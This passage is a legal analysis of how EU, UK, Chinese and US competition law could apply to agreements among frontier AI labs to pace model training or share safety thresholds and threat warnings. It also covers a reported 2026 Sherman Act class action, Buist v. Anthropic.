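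Merger control offers some support too. In 2017 the Commission found that a merger of the American chemical companies Dow and DuPont would reduce innovation in pesticides. It approved the deal only after DuPont agreed to sell much of its pesticide business, including most of its research organisation. The decision shows that the Commission takes lost innovation seriously, but it does not settle how far the Commission's jurisdiction extends, because both companies had large sales in Europe.

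Proof would be harder than in a price-fixing case. The Court allowed the Commission to infer higher import prices from the airlines' coordination because price-fixing is especially likely to have that result. Experience with agreements to slow down AI development is too limited to support such an inference. A lab might also argue that it used the extra time to make its models more reliable, which customers also value. The Commission would probably need internal documents showing what the labs had planned to train, when they expected to sell it, and whether they planned to offer it in Europe. A model that a lab has agreed not to build may appear only as a line in a budget, without the launch plan that a finished model usually has.

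### Is there any limit to the test?

Critics of the Intel judgment think it left the test with hardly any limits. Linklaters (2017) reads it as setting a very low threshold. Wolters Kluwer's *Major victory for Intel as CJEU sends case back to General Court* objects that the sale of some computers in the EU was enough, and predicts that the ruling will encourage the Commission to act as a global enforcer. In the critics' view, assessing conduct as a whole weakens the limits further, because the Commission can take a deal with little connection to Europe, describe it as part of a worldwide strategy, and base its jurisdiction on the strategy's effects. Intel warned of conflicts with other authorities and of companies being punished twice for the same conduct.

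The Court reasoned that assessing each deal separately would invite evasion, because a company could divide a worldwide plan into many small deals, each too minor for any authority to pursue. The plan as a whole must still have a substantial effect in the EU, so a strategy directed only at another continent would not meet the test. The air cargo judgments suggest that the courts do not always need this broader approach. Inbound freight met the test by itself, and the General Court considered the effects of the entire cartel only for completeness.

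This is a fair answer to the worry about evasion, but it does little to help companies that sell the same product everywhere. An agreement that slows the best models will have a substantial effect in every large market at once, and under Gencor, EU law can still apply when other places are affected just as much. For the four labs, the requirement of a substantial effect therefore mainly excludes very small or short-lived agreements from EU law.

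What counts as one plan may be a more useful limit. Under the 2026 judgments, the parts of an infringement need not complement one another. The Commission could assess the threat-sharing and pacing agreements together if the labs put them in a single document or used the warnings to check that nobody was exceeding the training cap. The effects of the cap would then bring the exchange of warnings within reach of Article 101. Labs could better protect the exchange by keeping it in a separate agreement, with its own staff and a purpose that does not depend on the pace of training.

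## How far does UK competition law reach?

Since 1 January 2025, the Chapter I prohibition has covered agreements that companies carry out entirely abroad, if the likely effect on trade within the UK is immediate, substantial and foreseeable. Before then, it covered only agreements that companies implemented, or intended to implement, in the UK. The change matters most for a pacing agreement among labs that develop their models only in the United States. An agreement that also bound Google DeepMind, which does much of its research in London, would probably have been covered even under the old rule.

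### The original limit

Section 2 of the Competition Act 1998 closely follows Article 101. It prohibits agreements that may affect trade within the UK and have the object or effect of restricting competition there. Its examples include agreements that limit or control technical development. But the original section 2(3) added a condition that is not in the text of Article 101. The prohibition applied only if the agreement "is, or is intended to be, implemented in the United Kingdom".

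The government chose this wording to keep an effects test out of UK law. The trade minister, Lord Simon of Highbury, explained the choice to the House of Lords in November 1997 (UK Parliament, *HL Deb 13 November 1997 vol 583 cc256-314*, 1997). He thought that economic effects alone were too wide a basis for jurisdiction, but he did not want companies to escape the law by signing their agreements abroad, so the bill copied the test from Wood Pulp. He added that UK law would not follow the European courts if they later adopted a pure effects doctrine.

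Lord Fraser of Carmyllie, for the opposition, proposed instead that the prohibition cover any agreement that affected competition in the UK and had a party located there, even if the parties implemented it elsewhere. Lord Simon opposed this as a step towards the effects doctrine. Lord Campbell of Alloway objected that applying British law to a company in Britain was not extraterritorial. The proposal did not become law, so under the 1998 Act a party's presence in the UK was not enough to bring its agreement within the prohibition.

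The European Court of Justice accepted an effects test in the Intel case in 2017, but the UK prohibition did not change. Conventus Law's *UK antitrust reforms* illustrates the resulting gap with the example of EU companies that jointly boycott British suppliers. If the companies implemented the boycott outside the UK, the Chapter I prohibition did not apply, however much the boycott harmed the suppliers. While the UK was bound by EU law, British courts could also apply Article 101, and in the Iiyama damages claim the Court of Appeal accepted that the article could apply on the basis of qualified effects. The UK lost this wider rule when it stopped applying Article 101 at the end of 2020.

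### What Parliament changed

Section 119 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* rewrote section 2(1) of the 1998 Act and removed section 2(3). According to legislation.gov.uk, the official database of UK statutes, it came into force on 1 January 2025. An agreement must still have the object or effect of restricting competition within the UK. It must also satisfy one of two conditions:

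- Under section 2(1)(a), an agreement "implemented, or intended to be implemented in the United Kingdom" is covered if it "may affect trade in the United Kingdom".
- Under section 2(1)(b), an agreement "in any other case" is covered if it is "likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade" within the UK.

In its April 2022 response to a public consultation, the UK government said it wanted the reform because it was concerned that conduct outside the UK can harm competition and consumers inside it. The official explanatory notes on *Part 2* of the 2024 Act likewise give the reform's purpose as protecting British businesses and consumers from anticompetitive conduct wherever it takes place. Conventus Law also points to a concern that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the prohibition, would otherwise have weaker powers than its counterparts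 abroad.

The reform reversed a long-standing British position. In a case about a worldwide vitamins cartel, the UK had told the US Supreme Court that jurisdiction based on effects was more controversial than jurisdiction based on territory. But Parliament could have gone further. Conventus Law noted in 2022 that the government might just delete the implementation requirement. The prohibition would then have covered any foreign agreement that restricted competition in the UK and "may affect trade" there, a much lower bar than the one in section 2(1)(b). The explanatory notes confirm that foreign agreements with more limited effects remain outside the prohibition.

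The new rule does not apply to agreements made before it came into force. If the Seoul commitments of May 2024 amount to an agreement between the labs, the old limit still governs them, at least for the original signatories. The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing arrangement in March 2025, so the new rule probably applies to it. Labs that turned their Seoul promises into a stricter common standard today would probably be making a new agreement.

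### The pacing agreement under the old and the new law

The result depends on whether any of the labs carries out part of the agreement in the UK.

| Pacing agreement | Made before 2025 | Made since 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Among US labs that develop models only in the United States | Probably outside UK law | Within UK law if the effect on UK trade is immediate and substantial |
| Including Google DeepMind | Probably within UK law | Probably within UK law, without proof of qualified effects |

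If the purely American version of the agreement capped the computing power for a training run, the CMA would have had to identify, under the old law, something the labs did in the UK to carry out the cap. The labs sell models to British customers, but the cap does not govern those sales. The CMA could have argued, as the Commission might, that the labs implement the cap by selling older models. If a court rejected that argument, the words "intended to be implemented" would not have helped the CMA, because they cover plans to carry out an agreement in the UK, and these labs planned to carry out the cap in Texas.

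Under the new law, the CMA can rely on the cap's effects in the UK even if the labs implement it only in America. As in the EU, those effects are foreseeable and probably substantial. Section 2(1)(b) refers to trade within the UK, so the effect can be substantial even if the UK accounts for a small part of each lab's worldwide revenue. If the four labs make most of the sales in the UK, a delay to their models affects most of that trade.

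Immediacy is again the hardest criterion, and the UK wording may help the labs. In the EU, the Commission could argue that competition weakens on the day the labs sign, but in the UK, section 2(1)(b) requires an immediate effect on trade. If the missing model would have gone on sale 14 months after the signing, British customers might keep buying the same models on the same terms until then, and the labs could argue that the agreement had not yet affected trade.

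The CMA could answer that labs under less pressure will charge more for their existing models, or improve them less, well before the 14 months are up. It could also cite Commercial Solvents, where the European Court of Justice treated a change in the competitive structure of the market as enough to affect trade. But that ruling concerned the condition that trade between member states be affected, which does not require an immediate effect. Without evidence that prices or terms had changed, the labs would have a somewhat better chance of staying outside UK law than outside EU law.

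The 2024 amendment makes less difference to the common-threshold agreement. If labs sell British customers models that passed the shared test, they are probably implementing the agreement in the UK, so the old law would have covered it too. The amendment does help the CMA when a model fails the test and is never released in the UK, because the CMA no longer has to prove that withholding a product counts as implementation.

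### If the agreement binds Google DeepMind

Now suppose Google is a party to the pacing agreement and has promised that DeepMind will observe the cap. To comply, DeepMind's managers in London might postpone a training run, move researchers to other projects or redesign an experiment to use less computing power. Each step would carry out the agreement in the UK. As in Dyestuffs, the subsidiary's conduct would count as its parent's.

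Google could reply that Wood Pulp was about sales to customers, and that planning research is not the conduct the Court had in mind. This is a reasonable reading, but it fits badly with a law that expressly covers limits on technical development. When companies agree to restrict development, they carry out the restriction where the development would otherwise have happened. Advocate General Wahl's opinion in Intel supports this, since he took the view that an essential part of the unlawful conduct must take place on the territory.

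Google could better argue that the relevant conduct took place outside the UK. DeepMind's researchers might work in London while the computers are in American data centres and executives in California decide which runs go ahead. If those executives cancelled a run and nobody in London did anything differently, DeepMind would be little more than a party located in the UK, and in 1998 Parliament declined to make location sufficient. The CMA would therefore look for evidence of changes in London, such as new research plans, reassigned staff or reports on compliance with the cap.

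With such evidence, the prohibition would have covered the pact before 2025 and covers it now, provided that the pact restricts competition in the UK. The government confirmed in 2022 that the reform would not change how the law treats conduct that companies implement in the UK. DeepMind's participation still helps the CMA in practice under the new law, because the CMA can use section 2(1)(a), which requires only that the agreement may affect trade. It does not have to prove that a model's absence from the market 14 months later has an immediate effect.

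Section 2(1)(a) does not require every party to implement the agreement in the UK, so an American lab with no British staff could be a party to a prohibited agreement because of what DeepMind did in London. Whether the CMA could obtain that lab's documents from abroad, or customers could claim damages from it, is a separate matter. Leaving Google out of the pact might not solve the problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in London. A real pacing agreement would probably look more like this version than the purely American one.

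The same reasoning applies to the threat-sharing agreement. If DeepMind's security staff in London send and receive the warnings, the labs are implementing the exchange in the UK. The exchange is still lawful unless it restricts competition. A signing ceremony in London would make little difference, because neither part of section 2(1) depends on where the parties sign.

### How UK law can diverge from EU law

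The UK and EU tests now look much alike. The government's 2021 consultation referred to "direct" effects, but the Act uses "immediate", the word used in Gencor and Intel. Until the end of 2020, section 60 of the Competition Act required the CMA and UK courts to interpret the prohibition consistently with EU law, as far as differences between the two laws allowed. Its replacement, section 60A, gives them more freedom to depart from EU law.

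Under section 60A, UK courts and competition regulators should generally avoid inconsistency with EU court decisions made before the end of 2020. They may depart from those decisions for certain reasons, including differences between UK and EU markets and new forms of economic activity. They may consider later EU judgments but do not have to follow them. Gencor and Intel are therefore the natural cases to use when interpreting "immediate" and "substantial", while the air cargo judgments of February 2026 are at most persuasive.

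UK and EU courts could therefore reach different results on the same pact. The 2026 judgments let the Commission treat several arrangements as one infringement even if they do not complement one another. A UK court could require a closer link, so a threat-sharing agreement combined with a training cap might be easier to defend there than in the EU courts. A court could also decide that AI development is a new form of economic activity, and that a ruling about platinum mines is a poor guide to when an unbuilt model affects trade.

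The UK test is also harder for judges to change, because it is in a statute. The EU courts developed their effects test through case law and can relax or tighten it in later cases. UK judges can interpret the word "immediate" generously, but they can't remove it. Parliament can change the test at any time without any other government's agreement.

The two systems already differ on abuse of a dominant position. The consultation had proposed extending the UK prohibition on such abuse, the Chapter II prohibition, to companies that are dominant only in markets outside the UK. The government dropped the idea because it was less sure that the existing law left a significant gap. The UK has therefore adopted the Intel test for agreements but has not extended its dominance rule in the same way, even though Intel was a dominance case. This would matter if one leading lab imposed terms on others, but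 a pact that the labs make voluntarily is an agreement, so the wider rule applies.

Ministers can also influence how often the CMA uses its wider powers. The government periodically gives it a non-binding statement of priorities, called a "strategic steer". The May 2025 steer asked the CMA to consider what competition agencies in other countries were doing and to avoid duplicating their work where it already served the UK's interests. If the Commission opened a case against a pacing agreement first, the CMA might wait for the outcome, but the agreement would still have to comply with UK law in the meantime.

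## How far does Chinese competition law reach?

China's Anti-Monopoly Law applies to agreements made abroad if they restrict competition in China. Unlike the EU and UK tests, it does not expressly require an effect that is immediate, substantial or foreseeable. China's competition authority, SAMR, would still have trouble applying the law to an agreement among four American labs that sell nothing in China. The connection to China would be obvious if a Chinese lab joined.

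### What Article 2 covers

In the English text in China Daily's *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), Article 2 covers "monopolistic practices in economic activities within the territory" of China. It also covers practices outside the territory "which eliminate or restrict competition in the domestic market of China". Under Article 3, monopolistic practices include anticompetitive agreements between businesses, abuses of a dominant position and certain mergers.

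The second part of Article 2 is an effects test without the EU's qualifiers, but a lab could still point to two limits in its wording. The harm must be to competition, and it must occur inside China, so a Chinese company that loses sales in Brazil has no complaint under Article 2 unless competition in China also suffers.

A lab might also argue that SAMR cannot act against a pacing agreement until the agreement has affected the Chinese market. *Anti-Monopoly Law*, a bilingual version on an Australian government website, gives the Chinese text beside an English translation. The Chinese text refers to conduct abroad that "produces" a restrictive effect, whereas Article 3 expressly includes mergers that only "may have" one. SAMR could answer that Article 1 lists preventing monopolistic conduct among the law's purposes.

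### Car parts and car carriers

Two cartel cases show how China has applied the law to deals that foreign companies made abroad. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handled price-fixing cases until SAMR took over in 2018, brought both.

The first involved 12 Japanese companies. According to SHINE, a Shanghai news site, eight makers of car parts met frequently in Japan between January 2000 and February 2010 to negotiate the prices they would quote for orders from the Chinese market. Four makers of bearings held similar meetings in Japan and Shanghai until June 2011. *China's NDRC fines auto parts and bearings companies*, a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that the car-parts makers' collusion affected 13 parts, including starters and wire harnesses. Toyota, Honda, Nissan, Suzuki and Ford used them in more than 20 car models.

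In August 2014 the NDRC fined ten of the companies a total of 1.24 billion yuan, then about $200 million. Hitachi and Nachi paid nothing because each was the first in its group to report the collusion. Denso, the second parts maker to report it, paid 4% of its previous year's sales, or about 151 million yuan (Zhou, Xie and He, 2020).

The second case concerned ships that carry cars, trucks and heavy machinery. In December 2015 the NDRC found that eight foreign shipping companies had colluded, and it fined seven of them a total of 407 million yuan, about $63 million. It published redacted versions of its decisions three days later (Jo, Bush and Shan 2016, *The NDRC fines ocean freight cartel*). DW's *Fines on foreign shippers* reported that the companies had coordinated prices for at least four years, mainly on routes linking China with Europe and the Americas. The South Korean carrier Eukor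 received the largest fine, 284 million yuan. Japan's NYK was not fined because it cooperated.

Like the pacing agreement, the shipping case involved competitors promising not to do something. Xinhua's *China fines shipping companies for price fixing* (2015) reported that the carriers had made "mutual non-aggression" agreements, promises to leave one another's business alone. The NDRC was therefore willing to punish such promises. However, the carriers were also selling transport to and from China at coordinated prices, so the NDRC did not have to rely on their inaction alone.

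All these companies did business with Chinese customers, and the car-parts makers had specifically discussed Chinese orders. The EU's qualified effects test would probably have covered similar conduct aimed at Europe. The cases show that China will punish a cartel whose members met in Japan, but not how far Article 2 extends to companies with no customers in China.

China's price-fixing case against shipping companies shows how one country's investigation can lead to another's. *China Fines Shipping Companies for Price Fixing*, a news report reposted on a Chinese trade site, quotes an NDRC official who traced the case to 2012, when some of the carriers confessed to price-fixing in the United States. Three Japanese companies confessed to the NDRC in August 2014. If labs gave evidence about a safety agreement to the American or European authorities, SAMR might learn of it in the same way.

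### Nvidia, Qualcomm and the trade dispute

SAMR's recent cases against American chip companies have coincided with trade disputes. In December 2024 it began investigating Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train their models. SAMR suspected that Nvidia had broken the conditions China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. One condition required Nvidia to give rivals information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of getting the products itself.

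The US government restricted exports to 140 Chinese companies a few days before China announced its antitrust investigation of Nvidia. Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations* treats the investigation as a step in the trade conflict and reports that Nvidia earned about 15% of its revenue in China. SAMR announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid.

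On 10 October 2025 SAMR opened a case against the chipmaker Qualcomm for buying Autotalks, an Israeli chip company, without notifying the regulator. China had tightened its export controls on rare earths the day before. SAMR justified the case by saying it had told Qualcomm in 2024 that the purchase required notification. On 1 November the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American semiconductor companies as part of a trade truce.

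The opening dates are weak evidence by themselves that enforcement is strategic, because the two governments were adopting new trade measures so often that almost any investigation would have started soon after one. The promise to end the cases, if the White House described it correctly, is better evidence, because a trade truce does not change whether Nvidia kept its commitments about Mellanox products. But SAMR could have had sound legal grounds for opening a case that the government later found useful in negotiations.

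The car-parts fines raised similar doubts. Miller and Kubota (2014), in *China fines Japanese auto parts makers record $201 million for price-fixing*, wrote that enforcement against major corporations had revived concerns about protectionism. Smith (2014), in *China hits Japanese auto parts makers with record fine*, quotes the official reply that "China is a country ruled by law". Smith also cites the Financial Times' observation that most of the companies had joint ventures with Chinese partners, so the fines affected domestic interests too. The official account is fairly convincing in this case, because American and European authorities were pursuing collusion in the same industry.

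The law partly supports both views. Article 4 puts anti-monopoly work under the leadership of the Communist Party and commits the state to market-oriented and law-based principles. SAMR would therefore probably give a legal basis for any case against a lab, but the timing could depend on relations between Beijing and Washington.

### Labs that do not sell in China

The four American labs have each decided not to sell officially in China, so if a model fails the shared test under the common-threshold agreement, Chinese customers lose nothing that the lab would have sold them. The same applies to models delayed under the pacing agreement, and Chinese labs that have not signed it remain free to develop models as fast as they can. SAMR would need to identify another way in which either agreement affects competition in China.

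Chinese companies may use the models from abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would bar companies under Chinese control. According to Li's *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*, an executive told the Financial Times that the policy, which also covered adversaries such as Russia, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This suggests that some Chinese-controlled companies had been substantial customers, even though Anthropic did not offer Claude in China.

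Suppose another lab still sells to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese games company, which uses the lab's model to write software that the parent sells in China. If the pacing agreement delays a better model, the company's games may improve more slowly. SAMR would still have to explain how this restricts competition in China. If the delay affects every games company equally, they may compete as hard as before, although SAMR could argue that a lost improvement is itself a loss of competition. If only this company depends on American models, it may fall behind its Chinese rivals, but its customers can switch to them.

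Unofficial use is harder for SAMR to rely on. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial scale" distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) responded the next day. If the accusation is true, slower progress in America could also slow some Chinese labs. But SAMR could hardly base a case on that slowdown without conceding that Chinese labs depend on copying.

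SAMR would have a more direct argument if the common-threshold agreement covered open models. Once a developer publishes an open model's files, anyone can download and run the model, including companies in China that could not buy access through an API. A failed test could therefore keep a model from Chinese businesses that would otherwise have used it, and SAMR could identify those businesses and the product they lost.

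The effect might also reach China through other products. A German company could build an American model into engineering software and sell it to Chinese factories. If the model improves more slowly, the software may too. The car-parts cartel also involved components, but its members had set prices for Chinese orders, whereas the labs would have promised nothing about the German company's sales. Under EU law, a lab could argue that such an effect was too remote to be immediate or too small to be substantial. Article 2 of the Chinese law does not mention either requirement, so the lab would have to argue that slower improvement in one supplier's software does not restrict competition.

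The third possibility is that Chinese developers are excluded from a shared standard. Suppose the labs set up a certificate for models that pass their test, and Chinese labs cannot obtain it. At first this might harm Chinese labs only outside China, which is not enough under Article 2. But a multinational bank might then tell all its branches, including the one in Shanghai, to use only certified models. A Chinese lab would lose a customer in China because of a standard that its American competitors wrote. This is the most plausible case against the four labs, because an identifiable competitor would have lost sales in China. The labs could weaken this case by opening the test to any developer on equal terms.

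Exclusion would also be the main issue if the labs jointly promised not to serve Chinese companies. That could look like a boycott, but none of the running examples contains such a promise. Chinese labs might complain that they do not receive the warnings shared under the threat-sharing agreement, but it would be hard to show that this weakens competition in China unless the information gives the members a significant advantage there.

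### When a Chinese lab signs

In the summit variant, SAMR no longer needs an indirect route. If the Chinese lab postpones a training run in Hangzhou because of the pacing agreement, it carries out the agreement in China, and the first part of Article 2 applies. If it withholds a model that failed the shared test, Chinese customers lose a product they could have bought. Article 2 can cover even the threat-sharing agreement if the lab's staff in China send and receive the warnings.

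Other provisions determine whether the law forbids the agreement. Article 17 prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or to restrict the development of new technology or products, which closely describes a pacing agreement. Article 20 allows exemptions, including for common standards, if the companies show that consumers share the benefits and that the agreement does not severely restrict competition. The common-threshold agreement has a better chance of qualifying than a cap on training.

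The American labs would not escape the law just because only the Chinese lab acted in China. They are parties to the same agreement, and their promises are part of why the Chinese lab holds back. SAMR could also rely on the second part of Article 2, since an agreement made abroad would have reduced competition for Chinese customers. The labs might answer that many other Chinese developers remain free to compete. This could show that the harm was small, but Article 2 does not expressly require a substantial effect. Collecting a fine from an American lab with no business in China would be much harder than collecting one from the Chinese lab.

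A Chinese lab is unlikely to sign a pact at an international summit against its government's wishes. If Beijing supports the pact, SAMR may have little interest in bringing a case. But Article 2 would not stop it from bringing one later if relations with the United States deteriorated.

### The Chinese reaction to the pacing proposal

Chinese officials and state media criticized Amodei's September 2026 essay largely because of what it said about China. The essay called for a slowdown and for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, and it warned of the danger of a Chinese lead in AI. On 14 September, two days after it appeared, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).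 Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* carried much the same answer. A competition authority would have the opposite complaint, that the labs had agreed to compete less.

Guo did not reject slower development itself. When asked the next day about the American calls for a slowdown, he said that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He also called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it.

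An editorial in the state-run Global Times used language closer to competition law, but made a political complaint about American power over the technology. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes it as accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes a similar remark about "technological hegemony" to the commerce ministry. Stan also reports that Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This is closer to a competition argument because it suggests that Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese rivals.

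In an essay published the day after Amodei's, senior security official Chen Yixin accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to the Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

In these published remarks, nobody invoked the Anti-Monopoly Law or called for SAMR to investigate. This is weak evidence about what SAMR would do if the labs signed a pact, because the foreign ministry does not enforce competition law and in September there was no agreement to investigate. Judging by the complaints about exclusion, a pact would be most likely to provoke a case if it set a standard that Chinese developers had no part in writing and could not meet.

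Beijing might be more receptive to a pact that treated both countries' labs alike. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV had set conditions in late August for talks on AI. Before any substantive discussion, the United States would have to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.

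## Does American antitrust law reach agreements made abroad or with foreign labs?

The Sherman Act is the domestic competition law for the four American labs, and since 1945 American courts have also applied it to agreements made abroad. Signing a pact in Paris would not exempt it from the Act, and foreign labs that signed could also be liable. But a 1982 statute excludes most harm to customers outside the United States, so European or Chinese buyers could rarely sue in an American court over a model that arrived late. American subscribers filed such a suit in September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google.

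### From Alcoa to the 1982 Act

*United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*, extended the Sherman Act abroad and was partly about a limit on output. Producers from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Canada had set up a Swiss company called the Alliance. A 1936 agreement gave each producer a quota, and any producer that exceeded it paid a royalty, which the Alliance divided among the members. A pacing agreement could work similarly if a lab that used too much computing power had to pay its rivals.

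A federal appeals court decided the case because too many Supreme Court justices had a conflict of interest. Judge Learned Hand held that the Sherman Act applied to an agreement foreign companies made abroad if they intended it to affect imports into the United States and it did. The quotas included metal that members sold to Americans, which showed intent. Hand then put the burden on the Canadian producer to prove that the agreement had not affected imports, and it had not done so.

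Alcoa left American exporters unsure whether their joint ventures in foreign markets might break the law at home. Congress responded with the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. The 1982 Act excludes conduct involving foreign trade, other than imports, from the Sherman Act unless it meets two conditions:

1. The conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on trade within the United States, on imports, or on the business of an American exporter.
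2. That effect gives rise to the claim, so the plaintiff's own loss must result from the effect on American commerce.

Imports still fall under the older rule, which the Supreme Court restated in Hartford Fire (1993) as requiring an intended and substantial effect in the United States.

As a result, the Sherman Act may not cover an agreement even if American companies sign it in the United States. Suppose the four labs agree not to release a model in Europe if it fails the shared test, but stay free to release it elsewhere. Their European customers bear the harm, so only foreign competition law is likely to apply unless the agreement also hurts customers or exporters in the United States. The common-threshold agreement is different because it also covers releases in the United States.

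### Is lost innovation a direct effect?

The word "direct" raises much the same difficulty as "immediate" does in Europe, and American appeals courts disagree about it. *United States v. LSL Biotechnologies* (2004) concerned an Israeli company that had promised an American partner not to sell long-lasting tomato seeds in North America. The US government argued that the promise deprived Americans of better winter tomatoes. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the claim two to one. It held that an effect is direct only if it is an immediate consequence of the conduct, and found it uncertain whether the Israeli company would ever have developed the better seeds.

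The appeals courts in Chicago and New York have since adopted a looser test that requires only a reasonably close causal link. The same pacing agreement could therefore meet the first condition in one part of the country and fail it in another.

The disagreement matters most for foreign labs. If a Chinese lab with no American customers postpones a training run in Hangzhou, a court in California could easily find the effect on Americans too uncertain. A French lab that sells to Americans has a weaker defence, because those sales are probably imports. LSL would give little help on jurisdiction to American labs that train in Texas and sell in Ohio, because the 1982 Act does not restrict claims about purely domestic trade.

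### Empagran: harm that foreign buyers suffer abroad

The Supreme Court interpreted the second condition in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), which arose from the worldwide vitamins cartel. The plaintiffs had bought vitamins outside the United States, in countries including Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama. The cartel had also raised prices in America, and the plaintiffs argued that this satisfied the condition because the American effect gave someone a claim, even if it did not give them one.

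The Court disagreed, partly out of respect for other countries' competition laws. It assumed that the higher prices abroad were independent of those in America. On that assumption, the foreign buyers could not sue, because the higher American prices had not caused their losses.

The buyers then argued that the cartel could not have kept prices high elsewhere without also raising them in America, since traders would otherwise have bought cheap vitamins there and resold them abroad. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington accepted that this might be true but still dismissed the claim. It held that American prices had to be the direct cause of the foreign losses, not just a necessary part of the scheme.

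### Who could sue over a pact signed in Europe?

Suppose American, French and Chinese labs sign the pacing agreement in Paris, and it delays better models worldwide. Whether a customer can claim damages in the United States depends mainly on where it buys the models and suffers its loss.

| Customer | Claim for damages in the United States? |
|---|---|
| An Ohio company that buys from an American lab | Yes, if it can prove the agreement and its loss |
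| An Ohio company that buys from the French lab | Probably, because its purchases are imports |
| A Lyon company that buys from an American lab | Probably not, because it suffers its loss in France |
| A Shanghai company that buys from the Chinese lab | No |
| The Dublin subsidiary of an Ohio company, buying for its own use | Probably not |
| An Ohio company that buys software built on a lab's model | Not usually under federal law, but possibly under state law |

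The Lyon company has a better argument than the vitamin buyers had, because the labs train one model for the whole world and cannot slow progress for Americans without slowing it for the French. But the American and French losses both result from the missing model, and the French loss does not result from the American one. The Washington appeals court would probably not accept a common cause as enough.

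The Dublin subsidiary's problem comes from a 2014 ruling on the LCD cartel, in which the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the phone maker Motorola could not recover damages for panels that its foreign subsidiaries had bought abroad. The obstacle in the last row is a separate rule that generally allows only direct buyers to claim federal antitrust damages.

An American customer with a valid claim could sue any lab that joined the unlawful agreement, including a foreign lab that never served it, if an American court had jurisdiction over that lab. Each party to such an agreement is generally liable for the whole loss.

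### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit about slowing AI development does not test these international limits, because American customers are suing American companies. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make those products in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the four as users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

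The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege that the four companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times their proven losses), according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

The complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. According to the allegations recounted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded the same day. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation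 "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The next day, Stan reports, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the labs' fears about safety are false. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between the most powerful companies controlled its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also do not object to the labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This is a small concession, because American law generally protects competitors that lobby the government together.

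The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Musk's lab, now called SpaceXAI, later tried to separate itself from the case and have a private arbitrator hear the claims against it. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. The judge has since refused to separate SpaceXAI's part of the case, as *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November. By early December the press had reported no ruling on whether the labs had made an agreement or broken the law.

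The plaintiffs could win such procedural disputes and still have their claims dismissed early. In another California case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by requiring it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge kept the case out of arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. That claim concerned a supplier's terms rather than an agreement between rivals, so its dismissal is little evidence of how strong the claims in Buist are.

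### Did the labs agree to anything?

The labs' most promising defence is that they never made an agreement about pace. Competitors may lawfully watch one another and reach the same decision. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that point to an actual agreement, not just similar conduct. The Buist plaintiffs can cite an exchange of statements, but none of the replies to Amodei specified a rate.

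Public remarks can help prove collusion. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington allowed passengers to pursue a claim that the four largest American airlines had colluded to limit the number of seats. The passengers relied partly on executives' public comments about "capacity discipline". But they also had years of data on how many seats the airlines had offered, whereas the Buist plaintiffs sued six days after the alleged agreement.

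Lehane's statement may be the plaintiffs' best evidence, since it concerns joint work that had already begun. Its value depends on what that work was. Comparing methods for testing models would look more like the threat-sharing agreement. Messages about when each lab planned to start its next training run would be much more damaging, but the plaintiffs would probably get any such messages only if the judge let the case proceed.

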